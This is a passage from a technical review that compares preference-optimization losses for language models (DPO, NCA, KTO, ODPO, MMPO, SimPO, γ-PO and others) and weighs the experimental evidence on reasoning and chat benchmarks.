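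The target margin for a pair with a certain label is thus still infinite, as in DPO. NCA does not answer the objection of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, but it gives the chosen answer's reward a finite target. With conflicting labels, both rewards have finite targets. An answer that wins a share p of its comparisons has a target of ln(2p), and its rival has a target of ln(2(1 − p)). At p = 0.7 these are 0.34 and −0.51, a margin of 0.85. DPO has the same target margin and differs only in that it does not fix the level of each reward.

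The next table shows the force, divided by β, that each loss applies to the log-probabilities of the two answers. The last three rows have the same reward margin.

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | DPO, up on chosen and down on rejected | NCA on chosen | NCA on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | up 0.25 | down 0.25 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.12 | up 0.60 | down 0.02 |
| 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.12 | none | down 0.11 |
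| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | down 0.32 | down 0.25 |

At the first step, the NCA gradient is half the DPO gradient. The two differ once the rewards have moved. If the chosen answer has lost probability, NCA mainly raises it again, while DPO applies the same small push in all three cases. The DPO column also shows that the loss never directly lowers the chosen answer's probability. That probability falls as a side effect of other updates, mainly those that make the rejected answer less likely, because both answers depend on the same model parameters.

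InfoNCA, a companion loss in the same paper, handles several rated answers to one prompt. The imagined task is to identify which of K answers came from the ideal model. InfoNCA divides the ratings by a constant α and converts them into soft labels that add up to one, then trains the model's implicit rewards, converted in the same way, to match those labels. With two answers and α close to zero, the loss reduces to DPO. Adding the same amount to all K implicit rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so InfoNCA also permits likelihood displacement. The version of NCA for rated answers uses the same soft labels but assesses each answer separately.

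### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived another loss that treats answers one at a time. They started from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, and a preference pair simply becomes two examples. With equal weights for both labels, the loss is

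desirable answer: 1 − σ(r − z)

undesirable answer: 1 − σ(z − r)

Here r is the implicit reward and z is the reference point, which is β times an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model. The method estimates this drift with little compute by pairing each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. If the model raises the probability of answers indiscriminately, z rises along with r and the loss does not improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the desirable answers.

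KTO weights each answer's gradient by σ(r − z) × σ(z − r), where r is the answer's reward and z is the reference point. This weight peaks at 0.25 when r equals z and falls as r moves away from z in either direction. A desirable answer whose reward is 5 below the reference point gets a weight of only 0.007, whereas DPO gives almost full weight to a pair with a margin of −5. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as protection against mislabeled examples, but acknowledge that KTO may also neglect examples that are merely hard. Unlike NCA, KTO has no finite target for the chosen reward.

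In one of their experiments, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with several losses and tested it on GSM8K.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0% |
| DPO | 40.0% |
| KTO | 53.5% |
| KTO with one answer from each pair | 50.0% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5% |
| ORPO | 36.5% |

KTO's gain of 13.5 points over DPO came from a dataset built for graded comparison, so it doesn't require correctness pairs. Treating answers separately doesn't explain most of the gain either. The version with log σ also treats each answer separately, but its gradient no longer fades for badly ranked answers, and it beats DPO by only 2.5 points. ORPO trains directly on the likelihood of the chosen answer and adds a comparison with the rejected one, but it did worse than the starting model. Settings also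 had a large effect. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced KTO's score to 45.0%.

### A likelihood term added to DPO

The simplest absolute term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a given text. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added it to DPO:

loss = −log σ(reward margin) − α × (log-probability of the chosen answer ÷ its number of tokens)

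"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" sets α, the weight on the added likelihood term, to 1 and, for GSM8K, sets DPO's β to 0.1. For a chosen answer of 100 tokens, the likelihood term pushes the log-probability up with a constant strength of 0.01. DPO's push starts at 0.05 and drops below 0.01 once the reward margin passes 2.2. The likelihood term therefore matters most late in training, when DPO has little effect on pairs the model already separates well.

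Pang, Yuan and colleagues used Llama-2-70B-Chat to generate 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, then sorted them into correct and incorrect by checking them against the known answers. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 correctness pairs. They built similar sets for MATH, a collection of competition problems, and for the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge. The table gives test accuracy after one round of training.

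| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 17.7% |

On all three tests, the gain from the combined loss is close to the sum of the gains from fine-tuning and DPO alone. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning adds 2 points, DPO adds 5 and the combination adds 7. So the likelihood term may help largely because it trains the model to imitate correct solutions, whether or not it also prevents damage specific to DPO.

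However, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers and then ran plain DPO, the second step lowered accuracy to 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH. On ARC-Challenge, the same sequence reached 83.5%, slightly above DPO alone. In mathematics, then, DPO undid much of what fine-tuning had taught, and the likelihood term had to be present during preference training to help.

On GSM8K, the log-probabilities of the chosen answers fit this account. They fell under plain DPO, particularly after fine-tuning, and rose with the added term. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew in every run. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, however, the chosen log-probabilities barely rose under plain DPO. Their curves were much the same on both, yet accuracy did not improve on MATH and rose 5 points on ARC-Challenge, so the chosen log-probabilities alone are a poor guide to accuracy.

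Imitation alone has a weakness too, because it can make incorrect answers more likely. When Pang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned only on correct solutions to GSM8K problems, the probability of incorrect solutions also rose, almost to that of the correct ones. Their pairs came mostly from the model being trained, and they say it's unclear whether the likelihood term is necessary when other models wrote the answers. That uncertainty applies to UltraInteract, whose pairs come from other models.

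### The Eurus and Mixtral experiments

In the Eurus experiments, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on correct solutions, then compared three preference losses. Chen and colleagues ran DPO and NCA on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and on the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The figures are average scores on tests mostly of mathematics and code, 12 in the Eurus experiments and 8 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

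| Model | Before preference training | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| Eurus-70B | 57.1 | run failed | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | – | 57.9 |

DPO failed on the 70B model because the rewards fell towards minus infinity. Yuan and colleagues plotted the implicit rewards for the 7B model during training with DPO, KTO and NCA. Under all three losses, the reward of the rejected answers kept falling and the reward margin kept growing. The reward of the chosen answers rose and stayed positive under KTO and NCA, but sank below zero under DPO. At the last step, the chosen reward was highest for KTO, then NCA, then DPO, the same order as their average scores. Yuan and colleagues conclude that raising the chosen reward is especially beneficial for reasoning.

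Three losses are very little evidence for such a link, because two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six. At 70B the order of accuracy reverses, with NCA ahead of KTO by 0.6 points, and the published curves cover only the 7B model. The losses themselves also affect the order of the rewards. NCA pulls the chosen reward back once it passes 0.69 and KTO doesn't, so KTO could produce a higher final reward even if the model reasons no better.

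Three single-turn coding tests account for almost all of the two-point drop in Eurus-7B's average score under DPO. The largest drop was on LeetCode problems, from 20.0% to 8.3%. NCA also lowered the LeetCode score, to 14.4%. DPO lowered single-turn mathematics scores somewhat, but gains in multi-turn tasks made up for this. Yuan and colleagues attribute improvements in multi-turn tasks partly to the preference pairs, which included multi-turn attempts that the earlier fine-tuning had left out.

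The results on Mixtral-8x7B don't fit the argument from sparse answers well. DPO lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 67.3% on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems that the model mostly solved already. On TheoremQA, which has university-level questions, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 26.9%. If the harm came from probability moving from correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy should have fallen at least as much on the harder test. The comparison is only suggestive, because neither test measures performance on the training pairs.

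Much of the Mistral-7B result is due to the model's starting point. Chen and colleagues began with an existing chat model that had not been fine-tuned on UltraInteract's correct solutions, so NCA could teach it those solutions for the first time. Two sets of elementary word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv, account for 86% of the model's total gain. Mixtral-8x7B had already been fine-tuned on the correct solutions before preference training, and NCA added only 1.6 points.

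None of these policies was trained on correctness pairs alone. Yuan and colleagues added all the UltraFeedback pairs to those from UltraInteract, so about 60% of the mixture came from a dataset of graded comparisons. Chen and colleagues used the same mixture. After this mixed training, NCA and KTO did better than DPO on reasoning tests, but it would take separate runs on each dataset to show which kind of pair caused DPO's weaker results. The two studies also share authors, data and most of the training recipe, so they are closer to one experiment on several models than to two independent confirmations.

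The settings may have favoured some losses over others. Yuan and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for all three. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate for KTO that is 2 to 10 times the best one for DPO, so KTO probably did well despite an unsuitable learning rate. In a search over settings on UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues found that DPO sometimes collapsed where NCA did not. We can't tell from a comparison at one setting whether a loss performs worse even at its best settings or just needs more careful tuning. This caveat applies most to the failed 70B run.

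### An absolute term for correctness pairs only

The Eurus reward model provides a cleaner test, because there Yuan and colleagues applied an absolute term to one kind of pair and not the other. This model gives each answer a score r directly, without a reference model. For UltraInteract pairs the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected))

For the other training pairs, only the first term applies. Suppose a reward model scores the baker's right solution at 3 and the wrong one at 1. The difference is 2, so the first term is 0.13, but the other two add 1.36 because the wrong solution has a positive score. With scores of 1 and −1, the first term is unchanged and the other two add 0.63. The absolute terms thus make zero the dividing line between correct and wrong solutions to any problem. When two summaries are both acceptable, there is no reason to force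 the weaker one below zero.

Yuan and colleagues retrained the reward model twice, once without the absolute terms and once without the comparison term. The first two rows below show how often each version preferred the better answer in RewardBench. For the other rows, each version picked one of 16 answers written by a Mistral model, and the rows show how often its pick was correct.

| Test | Full loss | Without absolute terms | Without comparison term |
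|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | 87.0% | 77.5% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 65.3% | 59.9% | 58.5% |
| MATH | 17.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| GSM8K | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| MBPP (code) | 43.9% | 42.1% | 40.1% |
| HumanEval (code) | 47.0% | 50.0% | 48.2% |

The absolute terms raised the score on RewardBench's reasoning questions by 9.5 points. They made much less difference when the reward model selected solutions, with gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points on three tests and a loss of 3 points on HumanEval. They also raised the score on difficult chat by 5.4 points, although the developers applied them only to correctness pairs.

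This result supports using an absolute term but not the explanation based on sparse answers. A reward model's scores don't have to add up to one, so lowering two of them doesn't raise any others. The improvement must come from something else, perhaps the fixed zero point, which lets the model learn what correct solutions to different problems have in common. The result is therefore weak evidence about likelihood displacement in a language model.

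### The argument on later models

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, make the same argument using Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. They argue that in creative writing it is enough for one answer to be "better", but in reasoning a model should make the correct answer more likely and the incorrect one less likely. Their loss therefore has two separate terms, −log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected)); a variant subtracts a running average from both rewards. This loss resembles NCA without the brake, so the chosen reward has no finite target.

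In their DPO run, the chosen reward stopped growing in the later stages while the rejected reward fell steeply. This is milder than in Eurus-7B, where the chosen reward fell below zero. Their complete method used about 4,000 pairs and raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points over the starting model, but part of that gain may come from the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro had corrected the model's own wrong solutions with as few edits as possible, so the two answers in each pair were nearly identical. That similar wording may instead explain why the chosen reward stopped growing.

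Lin and Han's experiments also help in choosing the absolute term. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected solutions steadily weakened the model's ability to follow general instructions, but neither DPO nor a loss consisting of −log σ(r(chosen)) alone did. Lin and Han attribute the difference to how strongly each loss pushes up the probability of the chosen answer. In fine-tuning, the push stays constant. In the reward-based loss, it shrinks as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the reference model, falling to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial strength at a reward of 10. The likelihood term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* also pushes with constant strength, so it may carry some of the same risk. However, Lin and Han observed the damage with fine-tuning on its own, and DPO's comparison with the reference model could limit it in the combined loss.

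Other recent work also reports trouble with DPO, but its explanations don't depend on correct answers being rare. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) builds on Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' objection to labels that are certain, and adds that suppressing wrong solutions harms the model because correct solutions share many tokens with them. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) compares DPO with KTO on pairs of software commands that often differ in a single value, and attributes DPO's failure to that similarity. *ChainPrune* (2026) finds that reasoning declines when DPO favours shorter answers, and attributes this to the chosen and rejected probabilities tending to rise and fall together.

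Plain DPO doesn't always harm reasoning. In experiments by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 6 points. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions improved its performance in mathematics. A fall in the chosen reward is therefore a reason to check accuracy on held-out problems, but it isn't enough to conclude that the run has failed.

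### Whether DPO is the better choice for chat

Chen and colleagues advise considering DPO for general instruction-following, based on experiments with UltraFeedback that did not give each loss the same data. The InfoNCA and NCA models were trained on four rated answers per prompt, while the main DPO model was trained on two. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores replies out of 10, InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52 and DPO 7.34. When people compared the replies, they preferred NCA to DPO 59.4% of the time and InfoNCA to DPO 56.9%.

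A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a fair test. It uses the same settings for both new losses and limits them to two answers per prompt, which makes InfoNCA almost the same as DPO. On MT-Bench, InfoNCA scored 7.38 and NCA 7.32. On AlpacaEval, another test of chat replies, their win rates were 90.7% and 89.9%. These differences are consistent with the advice, but they are too small to support it without repeated runs.

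Yuan and colleagues also measured chat quality after training on their mixture, and DPO, KTO and NCA each raised Eurus-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.15 to 7.38. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and KTO directly, training models of 1 to 30 billion parameters on the same human preference data and using GPT-4 as the judge. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size. With Mistral-7B, KTO beat DPO even when trained on only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%.

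These results fit Yuan and colleagues' more modest claim that a falling chosen reward does no harm in conversation, since DPO kept up on chat in Eurus-7B but fell behind on reasoning. The results give little reason to expect DPO to do better than an absolute loss on graded pairs.

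## The case for putting the size of the quality gap into the loss

Graded data often record how much better the chosen answer is, through ratings or labels such as "slightly better". DPO, KTO and the pairwise form of NCA don't use that information. Since 2023 several groups have proposed losses that do, arguing that a near tie and a strong preference shouldn't move the model equally far.

An early version appeared in the reward model for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Annotators marked each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The loss subtracted a margin from the difference in rewards, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues' Margin BT loss has the same form. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made Llama 2's reward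 model for helpfulness more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers were easier to tell apart.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) added the subtraction to DPO and named the result ODPO. Its derivation adds random noise to both implicit rewards. The Bradley-Terry probability is then the chance that the chosen answer's noisy reward exceeds the rejected one's. ODPO uses the chance that the chosen answer's noisy reward is higher by more than the offset, which equals σ(reward margin − offset).

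Two other proposals from 2024 do not change the reward margin. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss in HelpSteer2-Preference, which multiplies the loss by the strength label, produced better reward models than subtracting the label did. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) changed the target probability in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), arguing that a target of 1 overstates a slight preference. MMPO converts a label gap g into the soft label σ(c × g), where the developer has to choose the constant c. InfoNCA derives its soft labels from ratings in a similar way.

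### An offset, a soft label and a weight on the same two pairs

Suppose the fuller library summary scores one point higher than the shorter one, and that in a second pair the chosen summary beats a rambling one by four points. With m for the reward margin, d for the offset, p for the soft label and w for the weight, the three losses are:

offset: −log σ(m − d)

soft label: −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

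weight: −w log σ(m)

Let the offset be half the label gap, c be 0.5, and the weight be the gap itself. In the table, "push" is how strongly each loss widens the reward margin, with β left out. The fifth column shows the margin each pair reaches by the time plain DPO reaches 2, assuming every step moves the margin in proportion to the push.

| Device and label gap | Setting | Push at margin 0 | Push at margin 2 | Margin after equal training | Margin of least loss |
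|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, either gap | none | 0.50 | 0.12 | 2.0 | no finite value |
| Offset, gap 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 2.4 | no finite value |
| Offset, gap 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 3.6 | no finite value |
| Soft label, gap 1 | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.26 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Soft label, gap 4 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Weight, gap 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 2.0 | no finite value |
| Weight, gap 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 3.4 | no finite value |

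Only the soft label limits the margin. Its target margin is c times the label gap, and training narrows any margin that exceeds it. An offset moves the loss curve to the right, but with a single label the margin still has no finite optimum. A weight only changes how fast the pair is learned. So neither an offset nor a weight resolves the objection that labels treated as certain drive the margin towards infinity.

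Offsets and weights also have similar effects once the margin is large, although their formulas differ. An offset can at most double the initial push, because the push never exceeds 1. But once the margin is well past the offset, an offset of d has almost the same effect as a weight of e^d. Amini and colleagues set the offset in their experiments to the logarithm of the label gap, so a gap of 4 corresponds to a weight of e^(log 4), or 4. Late in training, their loss therefore treats such a pair much as the scaled Bradley-Terry loss does. At a gap of 1, the offset is 0 and the weight is 1, so both losses are identical to DPO.

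When annotators disagree, the choice between an offset and a weight also affects the finite reward difference that minimises the loss. If 70% of labels favour one answer, the Bradley-Terry optimum is 0.85. Adding an offset of 1 to every label raises it to 1.43. Equal weights leave it at 0.85, but weighting the majority's labels by 3 and the dissenting labels by 1 raises it to 1.95.

### What ODPO and MMPO achieved

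Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored two reviews for each prompt, and the scores determined both the preference and the label gap. The researchers trained each method at 14 values of β, sampled twice from every model, and looked for the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and closeness to the reference model. ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500 pairs.

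The reward was 1 plus the classifier's probability for a positive review, and 1 minus its probability for a negative one. Two reviews with opposite sentiment therefore differ by between 1 and 2 points, and their offset lies between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most half a point, so their offset is −0.69 or lower. A gap of 0.1 gives an offset of −2.3, which cuts the initial push from 0.5 to 0.09. Much of ODPO's advantage in this task may therefore come from nearly ignoring close pairs, since it requires little extra separation on the clear ones. Taking the logarithm of the difference also helped. Models trained this way reached a sentiment score of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 from the reference model, while those trained with the raw difference as the offset needed a divergence of about 1.

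In a second task, ODPO nearly halved the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model when trained on 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came close to ODPO. Such a large change from 1,000 extra pairs is odd, and DPO's failure at the smaller sizes may be partly due to its settings.

The third task used summaries of Reddit posts that people had scored on a seven-point scale. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODPO's summaries won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons with DPO's at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test posts, the standard error is about five percentage points, so only the 62% result is clearly above 50%.

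Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on Gemma models, using ratings from UltraFeedback and pairs from SHP, where the gap between two answers comes from readers' votes on Reddit. They drew about 55,000 SHP pairs evenly across vote differences, so the sample contained many close pairs. The MT-Bench scores below are out of 10.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
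| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Soft labels made little difference on UltraFeedback but a large one on SHP, where DPO left the 7B model worse than before training. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise in human preferences, which fits the theory, since a finite target helps most where the label is least certain. The MMPO versions also did better as reward models, averaging 75.6% on RewardBench at 7B against 73.0% for DPO, although their accuracy on safety was lower, at 71.1% against 73.7%. IPO also has a finite target, but it uses the same one for every pair, and the 7B model it trained on UltraFeedback scored only 6.50 on MT-Bench. If IPO's settings were reasonable, a finite target isn't enough by itself, and varying the target between pairs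 matters.

### Offsets that do not come from ratings

Many preference datasets have no usable ratings, but some losses with an offset don't need them. The best known is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives SimPO's loss as −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected) − γ). The reward R is β times the average log-probability per token, with no reference model, and the offset γ is the same for all pairs.

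An offset can't be interpreted without knowing β, because β scales the reward difference. If the baker's two solutions each have 20 tokens and their log-probabilities are −18 and −25, the averages per token are −0.9 and −1.25. At β = 10 the rewards differ by 3.5, which exceeds an offset of 3, and the loss is 0.47. At β = 2 the rewards differ by only 0.7, and the loss with the same offset is 2.40.

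Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with constant offsets of 6, 3 and 1. The win rates were 3.2%, 46.9% and 49.5% on data with small quality gaps, and 31.5%, 30.7% and 30.2% on data with large gaps. The offset of 6 lowered the win rate sharply only on the small-gap data, but a difference in β could explain much of that drop. Because β was 2 in the small-gap runs and 10 in the large-gap runs, an offset of 6 required the chosen answer to be 20 times as probable per token as the rejected one in the former and 1.8 times in the latter.

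Their own method, ξ-DPO, replaces the difference in rewards with a ratio. If a and b are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, the ratio is (a − b) ÷ |a + b|. It lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels. For the baker's solutions it is 0.35 ÷ 2.15, or 0.16. The loss is the squared distance from a target ξ, with a much smaller penalty when the ratio exceeds ξ. Fan and colleagues recommend computing the ratios on the training data before training starts, then setting ξ at the 90th to 95th percentile for data with small gaps and the 97th to 99.9th for data with large ones. The target therefore depends on the dataset and the starting model, but it is the same for every pair. The ratio also depends on how probable the texts are. Averages of −2.9 and −3.25 have the same difference as the baker's solutions but a ratio of only 0.06.

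*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes γ-PO, which gives each pair its own offset, computed from the model's current reward margin. The offset is larger for pairs the model already separates widely and smaller for pairs with a narrow margin. A penalty keeps the offsets close to equal. Sun and colleagues reason that a narrow margin indicates an ambiguous pair, and they show that for small adjustments the method approximates label smoothing, with more smoothing on the narrow pairs.

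Adding γ-PO to DPO and SimPO on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters raised the average score on two chat benchmarks by between 1.1 and 6.2 points. For one model, γ-PO's advantage over SimPO was 2.1 points on the original training labels, 1.4 points with 10% of the labels reversed, and 1.6 points with 20% reversed. If the gain came mainly from handling bad labels, the advantage should have grown with the noise, but it was smaller at both noise levels.

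The reasoning behind γ-PO is doubtful for correctness pairs. Suppose the model still prefers the solution in which 84 ÷ 6 = 16. The reward margin is negative, so γ-PO lowers the offset and weakens the correction. That makes sense if the label might be wrong, but here the label has been checked against an answer key.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues propose asking annotators about the size of the gap without using numerical ratings, because two people may agree on which answer is better and still use a rating scale differently. An annotator would instead see two preference pairs and say which one shows the stronger preference.

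Their loss applies to the stronger pair and uses the model's current reward margin on the weaker pair as an offset, so the model has to separate the stronger pair by more. The researchers treat this offset as a constant during each update, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. The offset could also grow without bound and destabilise training, so they cap it at 10 and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

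They built the comparisons in two ways. Random sampling draws two pairs at random, so a pair with a large label gap is usually the stronger of the two and gets trained more often. Iterative sampling matches every pair with two weaker ones, so close and distant pairs are equally represented. In the main experiment, the comparisons came from UltraFeedback's ratings, but the training loss never used the scores themselves. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six runs. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly. UltraRM, which judged the win rates, is a reward model from the makers of UltraFeedback. The last column is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

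| Loss | Accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate over DPO (UltraRM) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed offset of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Offset equal to label gap | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Weight equal to label gap | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Stronger-pair labels, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Stronger-pair labels, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

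Iterative sampling raised ranking accuracy by nearly nine points but produced worse answers than random sampling. The extra accuracy came from pairs with small label gaps, while accuracy on pairs with large gaps fell. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to weak and noisy preferences. Pairs with small gaps are numerous, so ranking them correctly raises accuracy, but learning to avoid bad answers may improve the output more. Developers who choose a loss by its accuracy on held-out pairs could easily choose one that produces worse answers.

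The same table has the most direct comparison of an offset with a weight. With identical ratings, the offset beat DPO in 61.3% of comparisons, and the weight beat DPO in 53.7%. HelpSteer2-Preference had found the opposite ranking for separate reward models, so results from reward models may not carry over to language models trained with DPO. A fixed offset of 1 beat DPO in 54.9% of comparisons, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from having any offset. The experiment did not test a fixed offset equal to the average label gap, which would have shown how much varying the offset between pairs contributes.

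The advantage of the new labels over ordinary ratings is less certain. The UltraRM win rates, 62.4% and 61.3%, lie within each other's margins of error. The new method also trained on twice as many examples as the others, because it used two comparisons for every original pair. In a smaller experiment with 7,500 pairs, the researchers varied the number of comparisons per pair. With one comparison, random sampling beat DPO 57% of the time, less than the 60% for an offset based on ratings. With two comparisons it won 71% of the time, and with four, 77%. So much of the gain may come from longer training.

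A more realistic test started from 5,000 pairs and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which preferences were stronger. The resulting model beat DPO 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the offset from ratings, though it was again trained on twice as many examples. So the method works with labels a developer could collect, and ordinal labels lose little compared with full ratings.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on ranking errors for linear reward models. One part of the bound grows with the sum of 1/d², where d is each pair's offset, so a pair with an offset of 1 adds 16 times as much to the sum as a pair with an offset of 4. Another part is the training loss, which rises with the offset. Large offsets therefore help only on pairs that the model can separate by that much.

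### Allowing for uncertain prompts

The same label gap can mean different things on different prompts. If a request is vague, annotators may disagree about the answers even when the average preference is strong. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper of September 2026, add a scale q for each prompt, which should be larger where preferences are less certain. They test two placements:

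scale on the reward margin only: −log σ(m/q − d)

scale on the margin and the offset: −log σ((m − d)/q)

The first version treats the offset as met only when the margin exceeds q × d. With q = 2, the offsets of 0.5 and 2 in the example of the two summary pairs become thresholds of 1 and 4, so an uncertain prompt requires more separation. The second version leaves the thresholds at 0.5 and 2 but makes the loss half as sensitive near them, so a shortfall raises the loss less.

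To estimate q, Khorasani and colleagues trained five preliminary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured their reward margins on the remaining fifth. They then trained a small network to predict q, limited to between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. The fitted q rises where the preliminary model's margin is below the offset and falls where the margin is above it. Uncertain annotators could cause a shortfall, but so could a hard task or an unusually long answer, and they don't claim that q measures annotators' uncertainty. They also prove that a single pair per prompt cannot determine q. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts they used from HelpSteer3-Preference have comparisons that could determine it.

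A third version applies the scale to both the margin and the offset, and divides each answer's log-ratio by its length. The table shows how often each method beat DPO on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3-Preference, according to the Skywork reward model. All the methods started from Llama models with 1 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Offset from the strength label | 50.6% | 54.8% |
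| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| γ-PO applied to DPO | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Scale on the reward margin only | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Scale on the margin and the offset | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Scale on both, with length normalization | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The combined method also did best on AlpacaEval at 8B, with a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% against reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. With a constant in place of the learned scale, the combined method scored 17.8% on AlpacaEval and beat DPO on 56.6% of the 800 prompts. The learned scale made a large difference in this setting, but without length normalization it raised the 8B win rate by only one point, from 54.8% to 55.8%, and which placement did better depended on model size.

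For the general case, the upper rows matter more than the winning one because they show how much strength labels help without the additional machinery. The gains are small. An offset from the strength label made no measurable difference to the 1B model, and the 8B model did slightly worse with MMPO than with DPO. These are single training runs, and Khorasani and colleagues didn't search for the best settings of every rival method, so the low scores are weak evidence of what ODPO or MMPO could do with careful tuning. They do show that earlier gains don't automatically reappear on new data.

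### Noisy ratings, arbitrary scales and length

All three devices depend on the label gap being roughly right. Suppose a judge mistakenly rates the better of two answers four points lower. A weight of 4 makes that error count four times as much as a mistake on a pair with a gap of 1. An offset of 2 raises the initial push in the wrong direction from 0.5 to 0.88 and keeps it high for longer. A soft label limits the error's effect because the push stops once the margin reaches 2.

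Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strength labels contain reliable information. For each pair in part of HelpSteer3-Preference, they held out one annotator's judgment and kept the case only if the others agreed on which answer was better. When the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, on a scale where 1 means "slightly better" and 3 means "much better", the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When the average was higher, the held-out annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases, so stronger labels are more dependable. However, the test excludes pairs on which the other annotators disagreed, and it doesn't show that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3.

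Amini and colleagues note that the right scaling of the offset can depend on the task, and the three devices differ in how much the scale matters. If a developer stretches a rating scale so that every gap doubles, all the weights double too. This works much like raising the learning rate and leaves the pairs' relative importance unchanged. An offset equal to the logarithm of the gap rises by 0.69 on every pair. An offset proportional to the gap doubles, so the required separation grows much more for pairs that were far apart than for close ones. The target margin of an MMPO soft label also doubles, unless the developer halves c. Comparisons of which preference is stronger are unaffected because they depend only on order.

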